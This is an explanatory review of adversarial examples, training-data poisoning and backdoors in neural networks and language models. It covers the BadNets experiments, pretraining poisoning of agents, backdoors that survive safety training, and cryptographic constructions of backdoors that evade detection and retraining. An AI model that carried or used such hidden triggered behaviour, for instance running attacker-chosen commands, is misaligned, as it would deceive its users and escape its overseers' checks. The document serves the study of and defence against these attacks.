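# Adversarial Attacks and Backdoors in Large Deep Learning Models

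## What adversarial inputs, poisoning and backdoors are

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate attempt to make it behave in ways its makers and users do not want, by exploiting the fact that it learned its behaviour from data. An attacker can feed a finished model an input designed to mislead it, or interfere with its training. Interfering with training can implant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes the model behave as the attacker chooses when a certain feature appears in the input, and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. The feature is called the trigger, and can be a phrase, a date, a topic or a mark on a picture. The behaviour it switches on is called the payload. Some authors call backdoors "trojans".

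The models discussed here are deep neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. What a network does depends on the numbers used in this arithmetic, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm sets them by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and gradually adjusting the parameters to shrink the difference. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do with an untried input. Nobody can check all of its training text either, and most people who use or build on such a model had no part in training it. Security researchers call all the points at which an adversary can influence a system its attack surface. Large models have a large attack surface, but it is less clear how much this helps an attacker in practice.

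### How a large model is made, and who could interfere

Many developers publish a finished model but little about how they built it. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Training a language model begins with collecting text. The Olmo team assembled a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from crawled sources and academic PDFs, and trained on a selection of about 6 trillion. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than thirty thousand years to read that selection, so software has to do most of the checking. An outsider can interfere at this stage by controlling some text that a crawler will pick up, without any access to the developer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining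 Poisoning* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who does not know the training recipe and can add only a small amount of text to the collection.

The next step is pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo. The team then added two shorter stages, one of 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one of 50 or 100 billion to prepare the model for long documents. To tamper with the training run itself, and not just the text, an attacker has to break into the developer's machines or work for the developer. Removing the effect of poisoned text after training is expensive, because deleting a document does not undo its effect on the parameters, and the sure remedy is to train the model again. For the 32-billion-parameter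 Olmo model, the whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, with 47 of those days spent on these early stages, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

A pretrained model continues text but is not yet good at following instructions. Post-training, the later and smaller stages of training, turns it into an assistant or an agent. The Olmo team trained its model on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. Anyone who writes, rates or supplies this material could tamper with it.

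Researchers differ on how exposed post-training data is to attackers. *Agentic Backdoors* treats it as usually private and safe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers increasingly take data for training agents from public repositories, where an attacker could plant samples. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, that developers may deliberately gather instructions and ratings from large numbers of people. The assumption that the data is private and safe probably fits a large company with its own data staff better than a small team that downloads its training set.

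Then the developer releases the model. Some developers keep the parameters private and let customers send queries over the internet. Others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Olmo also includes the training data and code, so that outsiders can trace a model's reasoning back to the text behind it. An open-weight model is a set of files, and anyone who can replace those files before they reach the user controls what the user gets. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the weights, the software that loads the model and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, among the targets of such a supply-chain attacker.

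A company might fine-tune an open-weight model (train it a little further) on its own documents and put it into a product. The company has seen neither the original data nor the original training, so to the company, the original developer is another possible attacker, as is anyone who offers it a version already adapted to its line of work.

Finally, the model goes into use as a chatbot or an agent. An agent is a program that acts on the model's output by browsing the web, editing files or running commands, and feeds the results back to the model. Users can now attack the model through what they type. A stranger who never touches the system can also attack it through a web page, email or document that they control and the model will read. The harm an attack can do depends heavily on what the model is allowed to do. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated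 chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### Crafted inputs, poisoned data, altered weights

An adversary can change the input, the training data or the model itself.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, so that a model handles it wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the phenomenon its name. They took an image *x* that a network *f* classified correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce that label:

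minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* in its permitted range.

The exact problem is hard, so they approximated the answer by numerical search. For every network and image they studied, they found a barely visible change that caused an error. These errors differ from ordinary mistakes on difficult pictures. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when the team added so much random noise that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after a far fainter change computed for that particular network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks also tend to give these wrong answers with high confidence.

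For a language model, the crafted input is usually text. A jailbreak gets the model to break its developer's restrictions. A prompt injection gets it to treat the attacker's content as instructions. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. One can measure the amount as a poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of all training data, or as an absolute number of poisoned documents. The two measures can give quite different impressions of an attack's size. A thousand poisoned documents are 0.1% of a million documents but 0.0001% of a billion, though writing them takes the same work in both cases.

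The third route is to change the model directly by overwriting some of its parameters, secretly retraining it, or altering the code that trains or runs it. Vassilev and colleagues include attacks in which the adversary builds the backdoor into the network's structure rather than its weights. These attacks require much closer access than writing a web page does, but they give the attacker much more control.

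Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and see the answers, while one with white-box access can inspect all the model's parameters, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Defenders can have either kind of access too, and an auditor with only black-box access is in a weak position. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack against it, so a defence has not been tested well if it has only faced attackers who were unaware of it.

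Backdoors usually come from poisoned data or altered weights, but not all poisoning produces a backdoor. In 2008 researchers attacked a spam filter by adding spam full of ordinary words to its training data, so that it began to block legitimate mail. This made the filter worse without giving it a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually expose this sort of damage. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because it changes a model's output on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, and overall accuracy may barely move. Unlike a backdoor, it doesn't let the attacker add a trigger to a new input later and get the payload.

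A backdoor also differs from an ordinary error, which nobody planned and nobody can trigger at will. An adversarial example exploits an unplanned weakness in an honestly trained network, whereas a backdoor attack requires dishonest training. In the longer 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to fool an honestly trained road-sign classifier with a sticker has to search for a pattern that works, while one who has corrupted the training can choose any sticker.

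### The BadNets experiments

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the original version of the backdoor attack, in which a user who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the network's structure, receives the trained parameters, and accepts the model if its accuracy on held-out labelled examples reaches some target. A dishonest trainer may do anything during training, but the model must pass the user's test and misclassify inputs that carry the trigger.

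Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and a small network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly when trained on clean data. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The team copied a random portion of the training images, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In one variant, the false label was always the next digit up, so a 3 with the trigger was labeled 4.

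Clean accuracy is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In these experiments the network classifies each image once, so the rate counts one attempt per input. A chatbot's answers vary, so interpreting its attack success rate requires knowing how many tries the attacker got. On the digits, clean accuracy did not fall, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. It still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. Raising that share made the backdoor more reliable but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

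The second experiment used photographs of American road signs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and the payload was to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues do not say what share of these images they poisoned.

| Experiment and trigger | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate (one attempt) |
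|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each shifted up by one | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |
| Stop signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Stop signs, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Stop signs, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that the trigger can be a physical object as well as a digital edit.

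In the last experiment, a second user downloaded the backdoored American network and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor survived but was weaker. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish network built from an American network without the backdoor.

Why does the user's test not catch any of this? Suppose a fraction *q* of the test inputs contains the trigger. The accuracy the user measures is then

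(1 − *q*) × (accuracy on clean inputs) + *q* × (accuracy on triggered inputs).

The user does not know the trigger and collects test examples from ordinary life, where a well-chosen trigger hardly ever occurs. When *q* is zero, the second term vanishes, and the backdoored model's behaviour on triggered inputs does not affect the score. A bigger test of the same kind hardly helps. If one ordinary input in a million contained the trigger, a test with 10,000 inputs would have about a 1% chance of including at least one. That one failure would lower the score by a hundredth of a percentage point and would look like an ordinary error.

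The test could have been useful in some cases. With the bomb picture as trigger, the backdoored network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, though the average over all signs largely hides this drop. A user who checked each type of sign separately, and had a network without a backdoor for comparison, might have become suspicious. But a user with such a network would not have needed to buy one, and the digit experiment showed no such drop. Finding a backdoor requires other methods, such as trigger inversion, which searches for an unknown trigger by working backwards from a model's behaviour or internal activity.

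In the BadNets paper, Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a cure for adversarial examples. They had a good reason, since neural networks are meant to recognise inputs with a certain property and treat them differently. But BadNets assumes that the attacker controls all of the training, so poisoning 10% of the data takes no extra effort. An outsider who wanted to poison a tenth of Olmo's pretraining text would have to write about 590 billion tokens.

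### From image classifiers to agents

Attacks on learning systems are older than deep learning. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, and *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) traces the first hidden trojan in a neural network to work by Geigel, also in 2013. Backdoors planted through poisoned data date from 2017, when BadNets appeared alongside a similar study by Chen and colleagues, who blended the trigger into the training images. Around 2020 researchers extended the method to text, using words or phrases as triggers, and then to large language models, including the *Sleeper Agents* models of 2024, whose backdoors survived safety training. The payload has changed from a wrong label in a classifier to a piece of text in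 a chatbot, and in an agent it can be an action, such as running a command on the user's machine.

Krčo and colleagues built a backdoor for speech models that doesn't require the attacker to control the inputs at the time of use. The trigger is one person's natural voice, learned from as little as two minutes of real recordings, so the backdoor activates whenever that person speaks. In BadNets, by contrast, the attacker has to corrupt the training and later put the sticker on the sign, and as recently as 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs. In Whisper-medium, a widely used transcription model, the payload appeared on 90.2% of new recordings of the target, with one attempt per recording, and on 1.7% of recordings of other people. Disguising the speaker's voice before it reached the model made the backdoor activate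 less often, but the team then adapted the attack to get around this defense.

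## The case that size favours the attacker, and the case against

Much of the worry about backdoors in large models rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Data: people cannot read a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, so they cannot rule out that it contains poison.
2. Capacity: a large network can store a rare conditional rule at no visible cost to clean accuracy.
3. Opacity: nobody can look the rule up in the weights.

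If all three are true, an attacker who gets poisoned text into the training data can expect the resulting backdoor to go unnoticed until someone uses it.

Each premise would matter much less if either of the others failed. If people could read all the training text, they would remove the poison, however much the network could store. If the network had no room for the rule, learning it would make the network worse at some ordinary task, and an ordinary test would reveal the loss. And if engineers could list a network's rules as they can a firewall's, they would delete the one that didn't belong.

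Suppose that checking the data, testing clean accuracy and inspecting the weights independently expose the attack with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. The attack then escapes with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). If each check works one time in ten, the attack escapes 73% of the time. If any one check always works, the attack never escapes, so refuting one premise is enough to defeat the argument.

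### Data, capacity and opacity in numbers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Olmo was trained on. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) gives an average silent reading speed of 240 words a minute. At that speed, and at three-quarters of a word per token, it would take 860,000 full-time readers a year to read this corpus. A corpus of 300 billion tokens would take 7,800 readers a year. A rich company could conceivably hire that many, but they would also have to be able to recognise poisoned text.

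El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) make a more general case in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. They estimate that all the world's books contain about 10¹³ words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade, so developers who want more text will end up using text from strangers. Strangers also write very differently from one another. Training averages gradients, which are lists of the small parameter changes that would reduce the model's error on some piece of text. If one person contributes *m* examples to a model with *d* parameters, that person's average gradient typically lies about σ√(*d*/*m*) from the true average, where σ measures the spread for a single parameter. For a billion parameters and a thousand examples, this distance is 1,000σ, so honest contributors are scattered widely enough that a malicious one need not stand out.

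El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that securing a large model means giving up a good deal of accuracy. But their mathematics concerns guarantees against the worst possible attacker, and a system without such a guarantee can still be hard to attack in practice.

The capacity premise is easier to quantify. For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits of information, so a sequence carried 704. Learning one sequence did not help predict another, so a model could predict its training sequences better than chance only by memorising them. The team calculated how many bits it would take to write down the sequences with the trained model's help, and subtracted this from the sequences' total information. As they increased the number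 of sequences, the difference rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for models with 32-bit parameters.

Other measurements differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, while *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 for a small module added to an existing model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work.

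Whether a model stores 0.8 or 3.5 bits per parameter hardly matters for a backdoor. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 3 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 47 bits to specify, and a payload of 100 tokens takes about 1,560. Storing both would take about 460 parameters at 3.5 bits each, or about 2,000 at 0.8 bits, in a model that may have 7 billion. The network needs more parameters to detect the trigger and suppress its normal answer, but the total would have to be 35,000 times the larger estimate to fill even 1% of the model.

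A network may have room for a rule but never learn it. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, they found that once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each sample and relied more on general patterns. Modern corpora far exceed the capacity of the models trained on them. A single poisoned document therefore probably leaves little trace, whereas many documents that repeat the same rule form a pattern of their own.

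Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when an attacker can plant a backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. They study a two-class learner that always finds a classifier with no training errors. Its memorisation capacity is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that it could label arbitrarily while staying correct on ordinary inputs. A successful backdoor attack exists if and only if this number is at least one.

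A spam filter might add up *d* weighted features of an email, of which ordinary emails only ever use *s*. No ordinary email constrains the weights on the other *d* − *s* features, so an attacker can put a mark in one of them and label the marked spam as legitimate. The filter then learns a large weight for the mark, and its accuracy on clean emails does not change. Manoj and Blum also prove that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, however many clean ones there are. That number grows with the flexibility of the family of classifiers, so their theorem gives no reason to think that larger models need less poison.

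In experiments on language models, too, poisoning had little visible effect on ordinary behaviour. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found no change in the ordinary test accuracy of its poisoned models. The poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* were as capable as clean ones at every stage of training. After post-training, they never produced the payload on a set of ordinary requests for shell commands, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples on versions of the triggered prompts without the trigger.

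However, none of this requires a large model. The BadNets digit classifier was tiny and lost no accuracy either, and a 1,600-bit rule already fits easily in 7 billion parameters, so it does not need the extra capacity of 1.6 trillion. If capacity makes larger models more vulnerable than small ones, it is probably because they can treat small groups of inputs separately. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 experiments in which they mislabelled training examples from one subgroup of an image or text dataset, and the attack worked significantly better on larger models. They attribute this to a larger network's ability to memorise a small group separately, whereas a smaller network would apply what it had learned from the rest of the data to that group.

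If the weights are too opaque to read, an auditor could instead try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases. Testing them all at a million a second would take 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. Four-token phrases would take about 200,000 years. The auditor would also have to recognise the payload, which is easy for an insult but hard for a subtle flaw in a program. The trigger might also be a topic or a date rather than a fixed phrase.

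But blind guessing is the worst way to search for a trigger. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), an input that only resembled the trigger produced part of the effect. Trigger inversion may be able to use such partial responses to get closer to the real trigger.

### Dilution, recognition and filtering

The case against also rests on the enormous size of the corpus. If an attacker contributes a fixed number of documents, each additional clean document reduces those documents' share of the training data.

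Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) make this dilution argument precise in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get a particular input right, any defence trained on *N* examples can tolerate at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones, and that an existing defence comes within a constant factor of this limit. The defence divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each group and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can spoil only one group, and the attacker has to spoil about half of the groups to change the vote. With *n* = 1,000, a million training examples make 1,000 groups, so the attacker needs roughly 500 poisoned examples, compared with roughly 500,000 for a billion training examples.

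Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only for some simple classification problems. Dividing a pretraining corpus among thousands of separate language models would also leave each one badly undertrained. The bigger problem is that *n* depends on the input. A common question appears so often that a small part of the corpus is enough to learn the answer. A strange phrase may not appear at all, which leaves hardly any clean text to teach the model how to respond to it. Attackers choose their own triggers, and they will choose strange ones. An attacker who targets an existing subgroup does have to overcome the clean examples in it. In the theoretical model of Gupta and colleagues, that attacker has to flip more than half of the subgroup's labels, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the corpus.

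Dilution works better against poison that simply makes a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained Olmo-style models after corrupting a share ε of the training tokens. The models' perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly they predict it, was higher than that of matching clean models by a fraction of roughly *C*ε^*a*, so a fixed amount of poison does less damage in a larger corpus. If *a* were 2, the value they derive for training that responds smoothly to poison, a corpus ten times as large would cut the damage a hundredfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with training time and model size.

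Halder and colleagues did not test for backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor barely changes as the training set grows.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer everything in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German, but models that start from the same weights can pick up traits from one another through such data. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these poisoned lists, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had produced for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned the name and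 to none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced at most 4% of answers in German.

The likely explanation is that every poisoned example combined the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (the name), so nothing in the data indicated which of the two went with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training then tends to link German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name leave the name as the only explanation for the German. This effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. Most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any given poison, so dilution may still help the defender there.

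Even if a capable model can recognise a strange instruction in its training data, that alone does not protect it, because the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to fit a document whether or not the model could have identified it as suspicious. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets containing up to 2% harmful data, and the larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, so size is not the only factor. A defender could instead ask a trained model to name its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) measures this ability and finds that one form of supervised fine-tuning was not enough to produce it.

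Filtering is a more practical answer, because software can read far more text than people can. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used a large language model to grade 460,000 web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades and ran it over 15 trillion tokens. This took 6,000 hours of processor time, which is about 130,000 times as fast as a person reads. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a more elaborate, multi-stage filter and reports that it took less than 1% of the computation for training. The FineWeb filter kept only 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, and models trained on these did markedly better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had expected that restricting models to quality data would greatly harm their performance.

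An attacker can write poison that looks educational, so a filter for educational value may not remove it. Suppose *K* poisoned documents must reach the model for an attack to work, and a filter removes a fraction *r* of poisoned documents. The attacker has to plant *K*/(1 − *r*) documents. A filter that catches 99% multiplies the number by a hundred, which is a serious obstacle if *K* is a million and a much smaller one if *K* is a few hundred. So the value of filtering depends on whether dilution works. Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, learning a backdoor-free classifier from poisoned data is nearly equivalent to identifying the poisoned examples. This suggests that defenders can't avoid filtering altogether, but Manoj and Blum assume that the defender knows the set of possible triggers.

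### The universal law of robustness

Size may also help against adversarial examples, which exploit steepness, since a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. Mathematicians measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest change in output per unit change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs a great many parameters to fit noisy data without becoming steep. Suppose there are *n* training points with *d* coordinates each, and the labels, which lie between −1 and 1, contain some random noise. Any function with *p* parameters that fits the points more closely than the noise level must then satisfy, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

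*L* ≥ √(*nd*/*p*).

Merely fitting *n* points takes about *n* parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with *L* around 1, takes about *nd*.

For a million points in 1,000 dimensions, *nd* is 10⁹. The minimum steepness is then √10 ≈ 3.2 for a model with 10⁸ parameters and 1 for a model with 10⁹. A function of steepness *L* needs a distance of at least 2/*L* to go from −1 to 1, so the most protection the smaller model could offer is a distance of about 0.6, compared with 2 for the larger one. The inputs are scaled so that all of them lie within a distance of about 2 of one another.

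The proof works by counting functions. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function that is nowhere steep takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property known as isoperimetry. The chance that one such function matches *n* random labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A family with *p* parameters contains roughly exp(*p*) noticeably different functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², and rearranging this gives the law.

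The theorem assumes that the inputs come from an isoperimetric distribution or a mixture of such distributions, that the labels are noisy, and that the parameters are limited in size and affect the output smoothly. The isoperimetry assumption matters a good deal because, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews later work that extends the law to the error measures common in classification.

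Even where it holds, the law sets only a minimum size and does not guarantee robustness. A model with 10⁹ parameters can be smooth, but training may well produce a steep one. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, though they stress that this is speculative. Robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The law is even harder to apply to language models, because text consists of separate tokens and cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

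Smoothness would not prevent a backdoor. Adding a trigger can move an input far enough that even a smooth function's output changes a lot. The extra parameters that allow a model to be smooth also give it more capacity to encode a hidden rule, so a larger model could well be harder to fool with small input changes without being harder to backdoor.

### What each side predicts

The disagreement is about how much work attackers and defenders each have to do as models grow, which researchers can measure. Nobody disputes that people cannot read the training corpora in full, and even small networks have room for a backdoor.

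| What to measure | If size favours the attacker | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text from outsiders | Enough of it gets past developers' filters | Filters remove nearly all of it at low cost |
| Poisoned documents needed for a backdoor | About the same number however large the corpus | A number that grows with the corpus |
| The same poison in a more capable model | The model learns the payload at least as readily | The model learns it less readily |
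| Later training on clean data | Backdoors survive, especially in larger models | Backdoors fade, whatever the model's size |
| Crafted inputs | Larger models are as easy to fool as small ones | Larger models are harder to fool |
| Audits without knowledge of the trigger | Auditors find fewer backdoors as models grow | Auditors do as well on large models as on small ones |

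## The case that a backdoor can be impossible to detect

Nobody can yet read a hidden rule out of a large network's weights, but better tools might change that. Cryptography supports the stronger claim that some backdoors escape every test a computer could finish in a reasonable time, including tests nobody has invented yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind.

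Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back and is satisfied with its accuracy. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company can sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the bank could discover the backdoor by examining the classifier.

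### What "undetectable" means

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. *Backdoor* takes the training data and returns a classifier *h̃* and a key *bk*. *Activate* takes the key and any input *x* and returns an altered input *x*′. If the two labels are 1 and −1, the altered input must satisfy

‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ γ and *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*),

where γ limits the size of the change. In BadNets, one sticker worked on every stop sign and anyone could copy it. This definition also allows a different trigger for every input, which only the key-holder can compute.

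Now let *h* be a classifier from honest training. A detector *A* is any program that examines a model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean", and whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, a number such as the length of the key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such program, the difference

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fixed power as *n* grows. The definition uses a difference because a program can always catch every backdoored model by flagging all models.

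The detector may have black-box or white-box access to the model. Either way, an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs, since the detector could then find it by measuring that accuracy.

Nobody knows how to prove that problems of this sort are hard, so the proofs are conditional. They show that any efficient detector could be used to efficiently solve a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution.

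### Hiding a backdoor behind a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version, in which the attacker divides the input's coordinates into *n* groups, picks a secret list of *n* bits, and adds a small circuit to the network. The circuit checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates in each group is odd or even and compares the results with the list. If all *n* match, the circuit overrides the network and outputs the sign of one reserved coordinate. Otherwise the network's output is unchanged. For a randomly chosen list, any given input passes the check with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about one in 10³⁰ for *n* = 100. But the attacker can make any input pass, and choose the output, by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group, plus the reserved one.

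The weakness is that the secret list sits in the weights, where anyone can read and use it. A digital signature scheme removes this weakness. Its owner has a private key that produces a signature for any message, and publishes a second key with which others can check signatures but not produce them. The backdoored model reads its input as a message *w*, a single bit *y* and a block of *n* bits σ, and computes

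*h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = (−1)^*y* if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) otherwise.

To get a chosen output, the key-holder sets *y*, signs (*w*, *y*) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the input.

A detector that only sends queries can distinguish *h* from *h̃* only if it submits a valid signature, and forging one is infeasible. The construction is therefore black-box undetectable. It works for any model and requires only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Even someone with all the weights cannot find an input on which the two models differ. However, that person might notice a circuit for checking signatures, which a loan classifier would not normally need. With one lattice-based signature scheme, the circuit fits into four layers, so it adds no depth to a deeper network, but Goldwasser and colleagues could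 not prove that it would escape white-box inspection.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, which protects the company's business as well as its secret. Someone who has seen many altered applications is no better at producing a new one, because old signatures do not help in forging new ones.

Retraining the model does not help the bank much either. The signature check always fails on ordinary inputs, and slightly changing its weights does not affect the output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent does not change them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network of threshold units can be made completely resistant to gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter the answer of at most one copy, so the majority stays the same and every derivative is zero, whatever the training objective. But a customer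 who tried to fine-tune such a network would easily notice that nothing changed. The theorem also covers only gradient descent, and adding random noise to many weights at once could change the answers of two copies, and therefore the majority.

### Tampering only with the random starting values

The second construction withstands white-box inspection. It concerns a method called random features, in which the network's first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ of the final layer, and the classifier is

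*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ).

Here each *g*ᵢ is a list of numbers drawn independently from a bell curve, *b*ᵢ is a random shift, and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in *g*ᵢ and *x*.

The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the customer's own data and cheats only when drawing the *g*ᵢ. Having picked a secret vector *s* as the key, the attacker draws each *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ falls very close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 3/2. To activate the backdoor, the key-holder adds *s* to the input. Each feature then becomes

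cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ) + 2π⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

because 2π times a half-integer is an odd multiple of π, and adding an odd multiple of π reverses the sign of a cosine. All the features change sign together, so their weighted sum does too. This works whatever weights the final layer has learned, provided that the sum was not too close to zero.

Along the direction *s*, the vectors *g*ᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Someone who does not know *s* would have to find it in a space of very many dimensions. In 2021 Bruna and colleagues proved that telling pancakes from an ordinary bell-curve distribution is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard.

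To complete the proof, suppose an efficient program could tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones. Given some vectors of unknown origin, one could use them as the first layer of a model, train the final layer in the usual way and run the program on the result. The program's output would show whether the vectors were pancakes, which would solve the lattice problem. Demanding the training data and the random numbers as well would not help the customer, who cannot tell the backdoored model's random numbers from honestly generated ones.

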